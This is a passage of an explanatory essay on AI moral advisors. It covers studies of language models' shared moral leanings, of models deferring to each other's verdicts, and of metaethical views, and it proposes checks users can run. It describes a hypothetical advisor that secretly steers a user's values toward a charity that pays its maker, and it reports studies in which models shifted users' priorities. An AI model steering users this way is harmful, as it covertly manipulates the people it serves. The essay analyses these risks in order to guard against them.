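Models can also share moral leanings. In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) asked 21 models from six companies to rate how wrong the behaviour was in 116 short scenarios, from 0 to 4. The scenarios come from moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. A nationally representative sample of Americans had responded to the same scenarios in an earlier survey.

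Models differed by company. OpenAI's, for example, were especially lenient about disloyalty, and all but the oldest formed their own cluster. But most models judged violations of care, fairness and liberty more harshly than the average American did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity more leniently. At nearly every company, the larger and more capable models differed more from the public.

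For Ana, this is a reason to expect the assistants to agree whether or not their answer is right. Choosing between her parish and distant strangers is partly a choice between loyalty and care, so several assistants might side with the strangers just because the assistants give loyalty less weight. But the evidence is indirect. In one of the loyalty scenarios, an employee jokes with competitors about his company's bad year, which isn't much like neglecting a cousin. Kirgis also cautions that the sample of models and scenarios is small, and he can't tell which part of training caused the lean.

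Differing from the public isn't necessarily a mistake. In a slaveholding society, a panel that gave less weight to authority than most people did would have had better values as a result.

### Whether the models give different reasons

Agreement is stronger evidence when the advisors' reasons differ, so it matters what grounds the models give. Machidon and colleagues asked both models and people which moral principles lay behind their judgements that an act was wrong. They measured overlap by dividing the number of principles that two judges both chose by the number that either chose. The average overlap was 0.69 among the three leading models, 0.42 among the human annotators, and 0.35 between models and people. (The last figure also includes four smaller models.)

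People and models often reached the same verdict for different reasons, but the leading models' reasons were more alike than people's were. In one case, someone is asked whether he should pay cash at a toll booth, and he says no, because he stole the car. All three annotators and all the models rejected this excuse, but two of the annotators said it was irrelevant to the toll, whereas all the models classified it as morally wrong.

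So if Ana's friend and an assistant agree, they may be less likely to have made the same reasoning mistake than two assistants who agree. This is only a modest reason to prefer a human second opinion, because the study had just five annotators, all from a broadly Central European background, and a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its answer.

### Asking in another language

Ana might try to get more varied answers by asking the same assistant in different languages. *One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 openly available models in six languages. For one set of dilemmas, it compared the models' judgements in each language with those of its native speakers, with 1 as a perfect match. The models scored 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi.

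The explanations varied less across languages than the judgements did. Farid and colleagues analysed the explanations from their best-performing model, Qwen3.5-27B, and found that utilitarian reasoning was the most common kind in every language except Hindi, where duty-based reasoning was most common. They conclude that changing the language changes a model's judgements without giving it the moral outlook of the people who speak that language.

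If so, a different answer in Hindi is a poor substitute for asking a Hindi speaker. The answer may differ because the model is worse at Hindi, and the resulting errors could lower the measured correlation between two answers without making either more useful, just as a coin toss is independent of every advisor but wouldn't help Ana decide.

### Agreement after models see each other's answers

The agreement rates on the Reddit posts come from models that answered separately. Sachdeva and van Nuenen then paired the models, showed each one the other's verdict and explanation, and let them answer again for up to four rounds. By the end, the pairs still disagreed on only 9% to 17% of the posts. GPT-4.1 changed its first verdict on 3% of posts when paired with Claude and on fewer than 1% when paired with Gemini, while Claude and Gemini changed theirs on 28% to 41%.

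The pattern was very different when the models answered in turn. GPT-4.1 had rarely changed its verdict when both models answered at once, but when Claude went first, GPT-4.1 agreed with it in the first round almost 90% of the time. When GPT-4.1 went first, the two agreed in that round only 40% of the time, less often than when neither could see the other's answer. The researchers estimate that each earlier verdict in a round multiplied the odds of GPT-4.1 giving the same verdict by about 9. The figure was about 5 for Gemini, and earlier verdicts had essentially no effect on Claude.

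When all three models took turns, they agreed on nearly every post, but the order affected their verdicts. With GPT-4.1 first and Claude last, they judged that the person posting was not at fault in more than 70% of cases. That effect disappeared when Claude went second.

An app that consults several models in turn and reports a unanimous verdict may therefore be passing on little more than the first model's opinion. Ana could create the same problem by pasting one assistant's answer into a conversation with the next. Sachdeva and van Nuenen ran each experiment only once, so the sizes of these effects may be imprecise. They also say that newer models, which reason before they answer, may behave differently.

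### What Ana learns from three matching answers

Suppose Ana asks three companies' assistants, each in a new conversation, whether she should help distant strangers before her parish, and all three say yes. This helps her check for drift, because the answer probably isn't a quirk of one product. If her own advisor favoured strangers only because of an accidental habit from its training, the other two would be less likely to favour them too.

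She has learned much less about whether the answer is right. Suppose each assistant is right about such questions 70% of the time. If a common source makes their errors as closely correlated as Spiro reports, her confidence should be about 72%, much as in the earlier example. If their errors are correlated only because some questions are harder than others, as in the example with easy and hard questions, it should be 85%. These studies don't show which figure is closer to correct, or whether the assistants are right about moral questions 70% of the time.

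None of the studies covers the leading models of autumn 2026 either. Newer models could be more independent, but the results so far suggest the opposite. The more accurate models in Kim and colleagues' data made more similar errors, and the larger models in Kirgis's data had moved further from the public in the same direction.

How much someone learns from the assistants' agreement also depends on which answer they agree on. If the leaning that Kirgis found carries over to questions like Ana's, it could explain why all three assistants sided with strangers. If Ben asked them and they all told him to put his family first, that leaning couldn't explain their agreement, so he would have learned more than Ana did.

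## What "better values" can mean if there are no moral facts

Ana's three assistants can be right about her question only if it has a right answer. Moral realists think moral facts give it one. Anti-realists deny that there are such facts, so they need another account of what could make an answer right.

Every test of improvement assumes a value that someone can question. If we say that Ana's values improved because she now relieves more suffering, Ben's priest can reply that we have assumed relieving suffering matters more than loyalty. If we defend that ranking by appealing to fairness, he can ask why fairness should decide. A realist can hope that these questions end in a moral fact. If there are no moral facts, "her values improved" may mean only that her values changed and somebody likes the result.

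### Subjectivism and relativism

*Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by Fin Moorhouse and Will MacAskill of the research organisation Forethought, defines the simplest kind of subjectivism as the view that one outcome is morally better than another if and only if you prefer it. If Ana says today that her values improved, she is right, because she prefers the new ones. A year ago, when she preferred her old values, she would have been equally right to say that the change would make them worse. The woman who learned contempt from fabricated crime reports also improved by her present standard, as long as she prefers being contemptuous. Nearly every lasting change counts as an improvement by the person's new standard, because people usually prefer the values they hold.

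Other subjectivists judge the change by what an idealised version of Ana would prefer. On this view, Ana can be wrong about whether she improved, but different ways of idealising her may give different answers.

Relativists hold that moral claims are true only relative to some set of standards, such as a community's. If the standards are the speaker's, Ana's friend can be right that Ana's values improved, and Ben's priest can be right that they got worse. Their claims don't contradict each other, although the friend and the priest would think they do.

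A relativist can still allow for moral progress. Sodoma, in *Functionalist Conceptions of Moral Progress and the Plurality of Ways of Life*, rejects the assumption that progress must lead everyone to the same values, and notes that ideas of progress were once closely tied to colonialism. She proposes judging a morality by its function instead. If that function is to help people live together, as in Kitcher's account of ethics as a social technology, Ana and Ben could both have improved. But a group may cooperate well by uniting against outsiders, so we would need a reason to count only some kinds of cooperation as progress.

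### Street's constructivism

Sharon Street (2010), in *What is Constructivism in Ethics and Metaethics?*, defends an anti-realist view on which people can be mistaken about their own reasons. Greif (2025), in *A Critique of Metaethical Constructivism*, explains the view using Street's example of two simple organisms. One values only its survival and the other values only its death. Neither value is a mistake, because neither organism has any other value to judge it by. But the first organism has a reason not to eat a poisonous plant, even if it doesn't know the plant is poisonous.

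One of a person's values can also conflict with the rest. On Street's view, something is a reason for Ana to act if the judgement that it is a reason withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of her other judgements, given the facts. The rules of this scrutiny are supposed to come from what it means to judge, not from morality. For example, someone who says he absolutely must be home by midnight, but sees no reason at all to catch the only train that would get him there, isn't really judging that he must be home.

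Suppose that a year ago Ana firmly believed every child's life matters equally, but gave only to her parish because everyone around her did. Then her change corrected a mistake by her own standards. If Ben had always cared most about his family but had talked himself into thinking this was shameful, his change did the same. In that case both improved, whether or not they are content.

Someone with consistent but appalling values is harder to criticise. Greif argues that if constructivism is correct, a perfectly coherent Caligula has most reason to torture people. But Jeroen Hopster argues that constructivists like Street can explain morality's apparent objectivity at least as well as realists can.

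Greif also describes Alex, a former member of the Ku Klux Klan who deeply regrets having joined. Alex learned no new facts before he changed, and nothing he valued as a Klansman counted decisively against racism. By Street's definition, he had no decisive reason to stay out of the Klan, so his regret seems mistaken. A constructivist could answer that Alex now has reasons to make amends, whatever reasons he had then. But a man who changed in the opposite direction could regret his former tolerance in the same way. Constructivism therefore works better for changes that come from learning and reflection than for what Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call genuine value change.

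Mistakes can also change what is right for a person. Suppose the advisor uses a bad argument to convince Ana that her loyalty to the parish is only a habit, and she gives it up. This was a mistake by her old standards, but she may have no remaining value that gives her a reason to help the parish, in which case neglecting it isn't wrong by her new standards. A manipulator could likewise make someone's new values correct for her by removing every value that conflicts with them. We could prevent this by always judging a change by the values the person held before it, but by that rule, Alex got worse when he gave up his racism.

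It may not even be clear whether someone has acted against a value or given it up. Greif imagines a smoker who values his long-term health but says "To hell with it!" and decides to go on smoking. He is making a mistake if he still cares more about his health than about smoking, but not if his values have changed. If values are lasting standards, smoking one cigarette doesn't show that he has stopped caring about his health, though smoking for the next ten years might.

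### Quasi-realism and error theory

Expressivists think that moral language expresses attitudes and doesn't describe facts. When Ana says that it is wrong to ignore a starving stranger, she is expressing her opposition to doing so.

The philosopher Simon Blackburn developed a version called quasi-realism to preserve the realist-sounding things people say about morality. On this view, someone who says it is true that cruelty is wrong is condemning cruelty again. Someone who says cruelty would be wrong even if everyone approved of it is also condemning it in that imagined case. A quasi-realist can therefore say that Ana's values improved, that this is true, and that it would be true even if Ana regretted the change. But the quasi-realist relies on her own values in saying so, and Ben's priest can rely on his own to say the opposite.

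Error theorists, such as J. L. Mackie, think that moral claims are attempts to describe moral facts, but that no such facts exist. On this view, "Ana's values improved" and "Ana's values got worse" are both false, much as any claim that someone is a witch is false. According to Wright's *Truth in Ethics* (1995), expressivists think that realists and error theorists both wrongly treat moral claims as attempts to state facts. An error theorist can still say that Ana is better informed, more consistent, or getting more of what she wants, while denying that this makes her values morally better.

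### Doubting one's deepest values

Ana may believe that strangers matter as much as relatives and still think she might be wrong. A realist can easily explain her doubt, since Ana may have missed the moral fact. Blackburn explains it using qualities he admires, such as information, sensitivity, maturity, imagination and coherence. He might hold some of his opinions because he lacks some of these qualities. On this account, Ana's doubt is the worry that she would abandon her view if she improved in these ways.

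Egan objects in *Quasi-realism and fundamental moral error* that this account fails for the deepest kind of moral error. He calls a belief stable if the believer would keep it through every change she would endorse as an improvement. Suppose Ana's belief about strangers and Ben's belief that family comes first are both stable. Ana can say that Ben is wrong, because she doesn't have to accept his starting point. But if doubting a belief means worrying that some improvement would make her give it up, she can't doubt her own belief while thinking it stable. Egan concludes that a quasi-realist must think that other people can be fundamentally wrong about morality but that she herself can't.

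This matters for people an advisor has changed. Suppose the groomed woman from the earlier example now counts a change as an improvement only if it deepens her contempt for her neighbours. Her contempt is then stable in Egan's sense, so she especially needs to be able to doubt it.

Blackburn replies that Egan confuses real improvements with changes that the person regards as improvements. The woman's contempt might not survive a real improvement, even though it would survive any change she regarded as one. Ridge (2015), in *I Might Be Fundamentally Mistaken*, accepts this point but thinks that Blackburn hasn't explained what state of mind "I might be mistaken" expresses. Ridge proposes that "might" is about which beliefs acceptable standards would permit, given the evidence. Roughly, Ana could then be sure that no improvement would change her mind and still accept that her evidence leaves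 room for error.

Ridge also points out that "improvement" here can be judged by the standards a person has now, by those she will have at the end, or by those she has at each step. He prefers the last. On that reading, Ana's old loyalty to the parish was unstable if a year of small changes led her away from it and she welcomed each one at the time. This doesn't show that the loyalty was a mistake, because each step could have changed the standards she used to judge the next.

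### The evolutionary argument against realism

In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, Street (2006) argues that realists can't explain how people would come to know moral facts. She argues that natural selection favored animals inclined to protect themselves and their young, and that the resulting basic tendencies influenced what people came to believe when they reflected. One of her examples is the belief that we have greater obligations to help our own children than complete strangers.

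Realists then have to explain how natural selection relates to moral truth. Street says that if the two are unrelated, people who rely on their values are like sailors who set out for Bermuda and let the wind and tides carry them. They might get there, but only by luck. Thinking harder wouldn't help, because people judge some of their values by others, and selection influenced those too.

A realist could answer that selection made people good at recognising moral truths because this helped them survive. Street thinks there is a simpler explanation. A parent who feels that she must feed her child leaves more descendants whether or not there is any moral truth about children, so a moral truth adds nothing to the explanation. If selection would have made people favour their relatives whether or not doing so is right, the fact that they do isn't evidence that it is right, because the likelihood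 ratio is 1.

The argument gives realists reason to doubt both Ben's loyalty to his family and Ana's concern for distant strangers. Evolution explains his loyalty more directly than it explains her concern, but her concern depends on the belief that hunger and pain are bad, and evolution explains that belief too.

Some realists resist the argument. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that the three main objections to the idea that moral attitudes track moral facts are flawed. Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, argues that the dilemma adds nothing to realists' existing worries about moral knowledge, because they have a defensible answer whether a particular claim about value is true or false. A realist could reply, for example, that if pleasure is good, creatures that evolved to value it are right about it, even though they never had to detect any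 moral fact. A sceptic will object that this assumes some moral knowledge.

Street thinks evolution helped shape people's starting attitudes, and that what is valuable depends on how those attitudes hold up when people check each one against the others. On this view, a broken leg is bad because people take it to be bad and their other values support that judgement. Street doesn't conclude that people should give up their values.

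### How an advisor could detect moral facts

Street says that any causal influence on people's values could raise the same problem for realists if it is extensive enough and if something other than tracking the truth better explains its effects. An advisor's training seems to meet both conditions. The texts it learned from, the people who rated its answers and the company's instructions can together explain why it favours strangers, without reference to moral facts.

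If a weather-forecasting system predicts rain and the day is dry, developers can use the error to improve it, but they can only correct a moral advisor using somebody's judgement about morality. A realist could say that human judgements respond to moral facts, and that the advisor inherits this ability or even reasons better than people do. This is possible, but then we can't use the advisor as an independent check on whether human judgements respond to moral facts.

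### Which tests still work

Even without moral facts, most of the tests can show something. This table compares what they show if realism is true with what they show on a view like Street's, where "better" depends on the person's own standards:

| Test | If there are moral facts | If "better" depends on her own standards |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Weak evidence that her values are closer to the truth | A sign of improvement if the approval fits her other values |
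| Legitimacy | Evidence if people who choose freely tend to choose better values | Evidence that the change came from her own judgement |
| Information | Corrects her derived values, though her basic ones may be wrong | Corrects her derived values by the standards she already holds |
| Consistency | Weak evidence, because false views can fit together | Central, because a value that loses out to her other values is a mistake |
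| Correction of an error | Evidence of a step towards the truth | An improvement if it is an error by her own standards |
| Agreement among advisors | Evidence if the advisors are reliable and independent enough | Evidence of what follows from the values they reason from |

Legitimacy can also matter for its own sake. If Ana doesn't want a company to decide what she cares about, hidden influence violates one of her own standards, whether or not there are moral facts.

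If there are no moral facts, agreement among advisors can't be evidence of moral truth, but advisors can still be right or wrong about what Ana's values imply. Suppose she writes down her five firmest convictions and separately asks three advisors which charity best fits them. The correct answer depends on her convictions and the facts, not on the advisors' votes, so the earlier arithmetic about independent advisors can apply. If Ben gave the same advisors his own convictions, they could name a different charity and be right in both cases.

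If Ana doesn't tell the advisors what she values, they will have to start from other assumptions. If they then agree, their agreement may show what their shared assumptions imply, but it matters to Ana only if she accepts those assumptions too.

### Whether better advice would bring people together

Disagreements like the one between Ana and Ben might disappear if everyone had excellent advisors and plenty of time. MacAskill says in Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* that a surprising number of people, including some who lean towards anti-realism, expect widespread moral convergence. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue against this expectation in *Convergence and Compromise*. They ask whether, under reasonably good conditions, most people with power would reach an accurate view of what makes the future good and be motivated to act on it.

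If moral realism is true, people may be more likely to agree on the correct moral view, but they may not act on it. That view would probably seem strange, or even alien, to most people. If moral beliefs necessarily motivate people, some may avoid learning the truth, much as people avoid lectures about giving to charity. If moral beliefs don't necessarily motivate them, people may accept the truth without acting on it.

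If anti-realism is true, Moorhouse and MacAskill see little reason to expect people to converge at all. Even two utilitarians who agree that only happiness matters could disagree about which experiences are happiest and how to produce them. People could also reflect differently, for example by giving more or less weight to their intuitions, or by letting themselves move further from where they started. A subjectivist could say there is one objectively correct way to reflect, but this would conflict with the doubts about objective moral truth that made subjectivism attractive.

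Present agreement doesn't reassure Moorhouse and MacAskill much. People with very different aims all want health and money, because these are useful for almost anything. People also face pressure to conform. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 after intense pressure from the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that people have reflected very little so far, so their views may diverge as they reflect more. Similarly, two people who start from the same place will still be close together after walking 10 metres, but they may be far apart after 100 miles.

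The walking comparison shows how large disagreements could develop, but not that they will. If two people set off across a plain from the same point, in directions one degree apart, they are about 17 centimetres apart after 10 metres and 1.7 miles apart after 100 miles. But if both are walking down into the same valley, they may get closer together. The question is whether moral reflection is like walking across a plain or into a valley.

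The argument is also strongest when people need to agree on nearly everything. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a moral view has ten independent parts and two people have an 80% chance of agreeing on each. They will agree on eight parts on average, but they will agree on all ten only about 11% of the time. This is a serious problem for Moorhouse and MacAskill, who think small differences in moral views could eliminate most of the value of the far future. Incomplete agreement matters less for someone deciding whether to give up his contempt for immigrants.

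The claim that the correct view would seem alien is also a conjecture. If it is right, a person's approval of a change in their values could be evidence that the change was not an improvement. Suppose 60 in 100 people whose values moved towards the truth approve of the change, compared with 75 in 100 of the rest. Approval then has a likelihood ratio of 0.8 for improvement, so it slightly lowers the probability that someone's values improved.

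Good advice might not help people who don't want to follow it. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine someone buying a birthday present who suspects that, after years of ethical reflection, he would no longer see why his partner's interests should matter more than anyone else's. He may buy the present anyway. They also note that politicians choose advisors who share their outlook. Ben could likewise choose an AI advisor that takes family loyalty for granted, and he might then never examine that loyalty, however many conversations they had. Moorhouse and MacAskill put more hope in compromise, which would let people with different values each get much of what they want.

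### Changes that are neither better nor worse

In the earlier made-up example, Ana ended up at 100 or 0 depending on whether she first heard the argument from distance or the one from loyalty. According to Greif, Street thinks there would be no fact about a person's reasons if those reasons depended on an arbitrary order. Street tries to avoid this dependence by having people start from the values they hold most strongly, because those are most their own. Greif objects that someone who starts from a weaker value is still making judgements, so this rule doesn't follow from what judging is.

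It may also be unclear which side is stronger. Ana might have one strong conviction that every child matters equally, and several weaker ones about her sister, her cousins and her parish. The idea of valuing something doesn't determine how to weigh the strong one against the weaker ones. If nothing else about Ana settles it, her change was neither better nor worse by her own standards, and even an advisor that knew everything about her couldn't find an answer.

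This doesn't mean that Ana's old and new values are equally good. If they were, any small improvement to the new ones would make them better than the old ones. But if she had also become slightly more patient, it would be odd for that to settle whether she should put strangers or family first. If it doesn't, the two sets of values are incomparable. Realists can accept this too, since there may be moral facts about some comparisons and not others.

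An advisor can wrong someone even when neither outcome is better. A student might have no more reason to become a nurse than to become a teacher, but she would have a fair complaint if an advisor lied to her about nursing to push her into teaching.

### Whether manipulation depends on moral facts

In *After Virtue*, MacIntyre attacks emotivism, an early form of expressivism on which people use moral judgements to express their feelings and produce the same feelings in others. According to the reading notes in Johnny Philosophy's *After Virtue, Chapter 3* (2025), MacIntyre thinks a society that lives by emotivism loses the distinction between manipulative and non-manipulative relationships. One of his examples is the bureaucratic manager, who treats ends as neutral and cares only about efficiency. If no moral argument is really better than another, an honest argument and a flattering lie may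 seem to differ only in how well they persuade.

But we can describe many differences between persuasion and manipulation without moral facts. The political movement's crime reports were false, and the woman would probably have trusted them less if she had known who wrote them. The honest advisor's question about the man's cousins appealed to standards he already had. We can say all this without assuming that contempt for immigrants is objectively wrong.

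According to Klenk, manipulators are indifferent to reasons, and such reasons can exist on Street's view too. Even if Ana's reasons depend on her own values, an advisor can show her a real reason or not bother to. Condemning manipulation doesn't require moral facts either. Ana can object to it by her own standards, and a quasi-realist can condemn it even in a society where everybody approves of it. An error theorist can't consistently say that it is morally wrong, but he can explain what the advisor did and why Ana would object.

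The distinction is harder to draw when an advisor tries to give someone a new basic value. Suppose an advisor had shown the slaughterhouse film to the woman who never cared about animals, and nothing else she valued gave her a reason to care. A realist could say that the film helped her see a moral fact. A constructivist can't say this, but can still ask whether the film was accurate, whether she knew why the advisor showed it to her, and whether she could have stopped watching. The answers can show whether the advisor's method was open and honest, but they don't show that she had a reason to start caring.

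### Acting without knowing which view is right

Ana doesn't have to decide between these views before she acts. Suppose she gives realism a 40% chance of being true, a view like Street's 50% and error theory 10%. She thinks there is a 50% chance that her values improved if realism is true. She has checked her new priorities against her other values, so she puts the chance at 90% if Street is right. If error theory is true, the chance is zero. Overall, her probability that her values improved is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9, or 65%.

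Now suppose three assistants that know nothing about her values all favour strangers. If their errors are as closely correlated as in the earlier example, their agreement might raise her confidence assuming realism is true by 22 points, from 50% to 72%. If it doesn't change the other figures, her overall confidence rises by only 9 points, to about 74%, because she also allows for the other views.

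These figures combine different meanings of "improved", and they don't show how much is at stake on each view. The argument that Ana should ignore anti-realism because nothing matters without moral facts works, at most, for error theory. If Street is right, Ana's own values give her real reasons, and she can fail to act on them. The stakes are also hard to compare because the views have no common scale. If Ana accepted each view's account of how much was at stake, she could end up following a view she thought had only a 1% chance of being true.

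Some changes count as improvements on most of these views. If a woman's contempt depends entirely on fabricated reports, correcting them is an improvement by Street's standard, and a realist who thinks contempt is bad will agree. Even an error theorist can say that she is no longer deceived. An advisor has much less reason to press Ana to care more about distant strangers. That would improve her values only if it is a moral fact that she should care more about them, or if her own values already support doing so.

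## Using the tests together

Most changes in values pass some of the tests and fail others, and the results depend heavily on how the change came about.

### Three ways Ana could have changed

Here are three versions of Ana's year. In each, she ended up putting distant strangers before her parish and was content. In the first, she argued the question through with an advisor that named its sources. She read them, looked for others and rejected some of the advisor's arguments. In the second, she asked an honest advisor for verdicts and absorbed its priorities without asking why. In the third, the company behind the advisor secretly took a fee from an overseas charity for each donation. That advisor told her nothing false, but it chose facts and arguments that favoured the charity and helped her adjust her other opinions to fit them.

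| Test | Argued through | Absorbed by deference | Steered for a fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval now | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Approval under better conditions | Unclear, because the order of arguments may matter | Unclear, for the same reason | Unclear, though learning of the fee might change her mind |
| Legitimacy | Passes | Partly passes: nobody deceived her, but she hardly used her judgement | Fails |
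| Response to reasons | Passes | Fails | Passes, with reasons the company chose |
| Information | Passes | Little change | Mixed: more facts, mostly from one side |
| Consistency | Passes if she settled real contradictions | Unclear, because separate verdicts may not fit together | Passes |
| Correction of an error | Passes if outside evidence confirms the error | No error identified | Passes if outside evidence confirms the error |
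| Agreement among other advisors | Weak support | Weak support | Weak support |

Approval and agreement among advisors don't distinguish between the three versions. Ana is content in all of them, and what other advisors think about strangers and parishes doesn't depend on how she spent her year.

To judge whether the advisor treated Ana acceptably, we should go by the legitimacy test, and passing the other tests can't make up for a hidden fee. If we counted passes instead, the steered Ana would rank above the deferential one, because she can give reasons and her views fit together, even though she is the only one of the three who was wronged.

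Failing the legitimacy test doesn't settle whether her values improved, because steering can lead to good values. But it makes some of the other results weaker evidence. Suppose passing on approval, reasons and consistency would each have a likelihood ratio of 2 if nobody had interfered, and that the three results are independent. Together they would have a ratio of 8, which would raise a 50% probability that her values improved to about 89%. If the company could have produced all three passes for any charity that paid it, the combined ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 50%.

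So when the tests conflict, we should usually discount approval first, then any other result the advisor could have arranged. Evidence outside the advisor's control still counts as much as before. If Ana used to believe that money sent abroad never arrives, and independent audits show that it does, she should keep that correction no matter who paid for her to hear it. She can then reconsider the other changes.

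### Checks a person can carry out

Before a series of conversations about giving, Ana could write down what matters to her, in what order, and what would change her mind. Comparing this record with her later views would catch drift she hadn't noticed. An evaluator could also use it to find where a new standard entered the conversation. Sharma and colleagues' coding rules distinguish between applying values the user has stated and introducing a premise the user never endorsed. An AI system that tells Ana to take a job because she said she values stability is applying her stated values, but if it tells her to take the job because stability matters more than adventure, when she never said so, it is introducing a premise of its own.

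The record shows that her standards changed, but not whether they improved. The man who despised immigrants could have kept a record too, and it would have contained his contempt. Writing down values may also affect them. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) cites earlier research in which asking people to reflect on their values changed the priorities they reported. Experimenters often record people's views before giving them advice, but they do this to measure the advice's influence and haven't shown that keeping such a record protects anyone.

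Next, Ana could hear the opposite case from an equally able advisor that hasn't seen the first conversation. This catches one-sided facts, and arguments that would have persuaded her of either side. The Scholarly Kitchen's *When Your AI Knows You Too Well* (2026) similarly advises researchers to withhold the answer they favour until the model has replied, keep advocate and sceptic in separate conversations, and compare answers from a personalised account with those from one that has no information about them. The last precaution matters because, according to *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025), models adapted to a particular user are more persuasive than generic ones.

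*Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?* (Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype called CONSIDER that combines these two steps. The user picks a topic such as abortion, and an AI system asks what they believe, why, and how strongly. It writes a summary, which the user confirms or corrects. A second system turns the summary into a profile of someone who disagrees, including that person's values and the commitments they won't give up. A third argues as that person. Fixing the profile in advance is meant to stop the opponent from gradually adopting the user's wording and assumptions. Finally, other systems analyse where the two sides agreed and differed.

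The tool aims to help people understand their own values, whether or not they change their minds. Sixteen experts tried it in February 2026 and discussed the risks that users might treat the conversation as a contest, become more stubborn, or adopt the system's description of their beliefs as their own. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues report no results on whether it clarifies anyone's values. The prototype also runs on Llama 3, an older model from Meta, and can't search for evidence, so its opposing arguments might be much weaker than those Ana heard from her own advisor.

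The closest result with ordinary users is about factual beliefs. In the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues, a second conversation that corrected the first one's false claims lowered belief in the conspiracy below its starting level. But the side that speaks last may have an advantage, so Ana should vary which side goes first from one question to the next.

Time away from the advisor exposes shifts that last only while the conversation is fresh. Rahman and colleagues tested something like this with 200 US adults, who advised strangers on three dilemmas and completed a values questionnaire after each. Before advising on the second dilemma, 150 of them chatted with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The researchers had told the models to help people think without recommending anything or advocating any value. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written list of considerations.

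Compared with the readers, those who chatted came to favour personal interests, especially achievement and power, over concern for others and tradition. The shift was 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale, depending on the model. After the third dilemma, which nobody discussed with an AI system, the difference was close to zero. People's ratings of the AI system didn't predict who had shifted.

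A session typically took less than half an hour, so even a short break may undo a mild influence. A break may not undo deliberate persuasion, since the shifts Teng and colleagues produced were still there after two weeks. If Ana's new view fades, that isn't evidence it was wrong, because she may have seen something true and slipped back into habit.

After the break, she could restate her reasons without help and apply them to a case she never discussed with the advisor, to check whether she is deferring to it. The new case matters because people can repeat an argument they don't understand. In the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, participants wrote their advice themselves, with pasting disabled, but it still resembled their own conversation with the model more than someone else's conversation with the same model about the same dilemma. Lyu and colleagues found that a shift carried over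 to new policy questions, but they didn't test whether people could explain it unaided.

None of these steps would reveal the fee in the third version of Ana's year. Someone has to find out who pays for the advisor and what instructions it has.

### An advisor that questions its user

Some philosophers would build such checks into the advisor. Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, proposes a personalised advisor that keeps two models of its user, one of who she is and one of who she wants to be, and tries to narrow the gap. Both models need revising as she changes. The advisor will indulge every excuse if it always accepts what she says today, but it will block real change if it holds her to what she said at the start. Lang calls this dilemma the Anchoring Problem.

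Suppose the advisor models Ana as an aspiring vegetarian, but after a ham supper she says she doesn't want to be a vegetarian. Lang considers three explanations. The model may have been wrong all along, her values may have changed, or she may still hold the value and be denying it to excuse eating the ham. The advisor should ask her questions to find out which. If she is honest and knows herself, "I never cared about that" suggests the first explanation and "I no longer care" the second. Guilt or a sense of having betrayed herself suggests the third, while feeling estranged from the old value suggests a real change. These signs can mislead, as Huck Finn's guilt about helping Jim shows. If the evidence is unclear, the advisor should leave its models as they are for now.

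Lang calls this exchange co-reasoning. Both sides must give reasons, and the advisor can demand more from the user when a change is abrupt, large and poorly motivated. This would help with a sudden conversion but could easily miss slow steering. If a company shifted Ana's values a little each week, with a plausible argument each time, each change would be small and well motivated, so the advisor would demand the least justification for it.

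Lang accepts that the advisor might implant a value while claiming to describe one, especially in people who are isolated or trust it too much. He would keep its influence low by default, for example by limiting it to text and to facts stated with as little bias as possible. The experiment by Rahman and colleagues suggests that even these limits wouldn't make the advisor neutral, because models that recommended nothing still shifted people's priorities for a while. Lang's proposal is philosophical, and he reports no trial of it.

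### Who controls the advisor

In *Dropping Anchor in Rough Seas*, the philosopher Matthieu Queloz (2025) objects that questions and reasons don't protect a user from whoever controls the advisor. He draws on Judith Shklar's liberalism of fear, which puts preventing the worst abuses of power ahead of achieving the greatest good. He argues that personalisation could help entrench domination by turning injustices into private projects of self-improvement. For example, an advisor might help an underpaid worker become more patient.

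*Digital Domination* (2025) draws on the republican view of freedom, which holds that people are dominated if someone can shape their thoughts without answering to them, even if that person never uses the power. By this standard, the honest advisors in the first two versions of Ana's year could also be a problem if their makers could start steering her tomorrow. The makers' motives needn't be commercial. Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026), a tentative research note, describes big benefits from giving AI systems drives to help society beyond the user. An advisor with such drives might not be neutral between Ana's parish and strangers.

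Queloz also doubts that a person and an AI advisor can reason as equals. If they disagreed about what Ana values, the advisor could tell her that "you felt differently on these 132 prior occasions", and she may find its superhuman memory hard to resist.

In *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors*, Lang (2026) replies that a properly personalised advisor would have a "single intake valve". Once paired with Ana, it would take in only what she tells it and the data she provides, so third parties could not influence it directly. They could still influence it through its built-in assumptions about logic, evidence and how values change, which he suggests disclosing. As for the 132 occasions, he thinks strong evidence should be hard to resist. If 30 friends and relatives told Ana the same thing, or she found the same pattern in her diary, she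 ought to take it seriously.

The valve would help against a charity that tried to buy influence after Ana started using the advisor. It would help less against the company that trained the advisor and can update it. Lang admits that it would be hard to verify that an advisor wasn't a Trojan horse for someone else's values.

His comparison with a diary works if Ana can read the 132 entries herself. But the entries show what she used to value, so the day after a real change, all of them will be evidence against it. A long record is therefore better evidence of whether she once held a value than of whether she still does.

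Queloz proposes three constraints: prioritise preventing domination, let the public contest the norms that advisors follow, and recognise civic burdens that can't be personalised. Lang accepts the first, and accepts the second with reservations about how far democratic control should go. He rejects building the third into the advisor, because an advisor that pushed civic beliefs on its user would no longer be personalised.

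### Limits on how far an advisor may move someone

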